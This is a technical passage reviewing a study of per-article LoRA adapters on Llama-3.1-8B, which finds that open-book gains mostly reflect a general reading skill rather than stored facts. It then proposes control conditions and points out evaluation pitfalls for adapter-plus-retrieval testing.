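Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mostly Reading* that scores with the document in the prompt mostly measure a general reading skill. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using eight questions per article and keeping four for testing.

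They tested each adapter in two ways. In the open-book test, the model had the article in its prompt. In the other, it had to fill in a missing fact without the article, in a sentence form that no adapter had seen in training. They then replaced each article's adapter with one trained on a different article. The next table covers collections of at least 16 articles and shows how much of the original adapter's advantage over the untouched model each alternative kept.

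| | With the article | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Another article's adapter | 82% | 2% |
| Merged adapters | 87–89% | 12–16% |
| One adapter trained on the collection | 99% | 94% |

An adapter trained on a different article thus did nearly as well as the right one when the text was provided, but added almost nothing without it. The contrast was even clearer for adapters trained on an article's questions but not its text. They scored 0.773 in the open-book test, close to the 0.822 of normally trained adapters, but recalled fewer of the missing facts than the model with no adapter did.

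The estimates from tests without the article are uncertain, because there were only three facts per article and the original model had probably been trained on Wikipedia. The plausible range for another article's adapter is −19 to 17 percent. The difference from the open-book test is still far too large to be due to chance.

The news study's results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest a smaller role for reading skill than Pulici and colleagues' results do, possibly because the two studies scored answers differently. Pulici and colleagues measured word overlap, which rewards short answers, while the judge in the news study ignored length. Pulici and colleagues also asked questions in a format that every adapter, but not the untouched model, had been trained on, so any adapter could raise the score by teaching the format. The studies also used different controls, one a general adapter trained on many documents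 and the other an adapter for one random article.

Simply removing the document isn't a sufficient control. When Pulici and colleagues asked ordinary questions without the article, adapters trained without its text scored 0.426 and normal ones 0.399, because the familiar question format still helped. A sound test of an adapter combined with retrieval needs facts newer than the model and five conditions:

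- the retrieved text alone
- the text with the matching adapter
- the text with adapters for unrelated documents, averaged over several
- the matching adapter without the text, using a question form absent from training
- the untouched model with that same question form and no text

Every condition should use the same number format and answer settings, and tests for the handheld device should use the format the device will run. Pulici and colleagues found that evaluating adapters in 16-bit, instead of the 4-bit format used in training, had inflated the measured gain in recall by 0.045, when the corrected gain was only 0.094. They also found that a default limit of 1,024 tokens had removed every training answer from 44 percent of the articles without an error message.

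If the unrelated adapters help as much as the matching one, a single general adapter for reading retrieved text can replace the separate ones trained and stored for each document.
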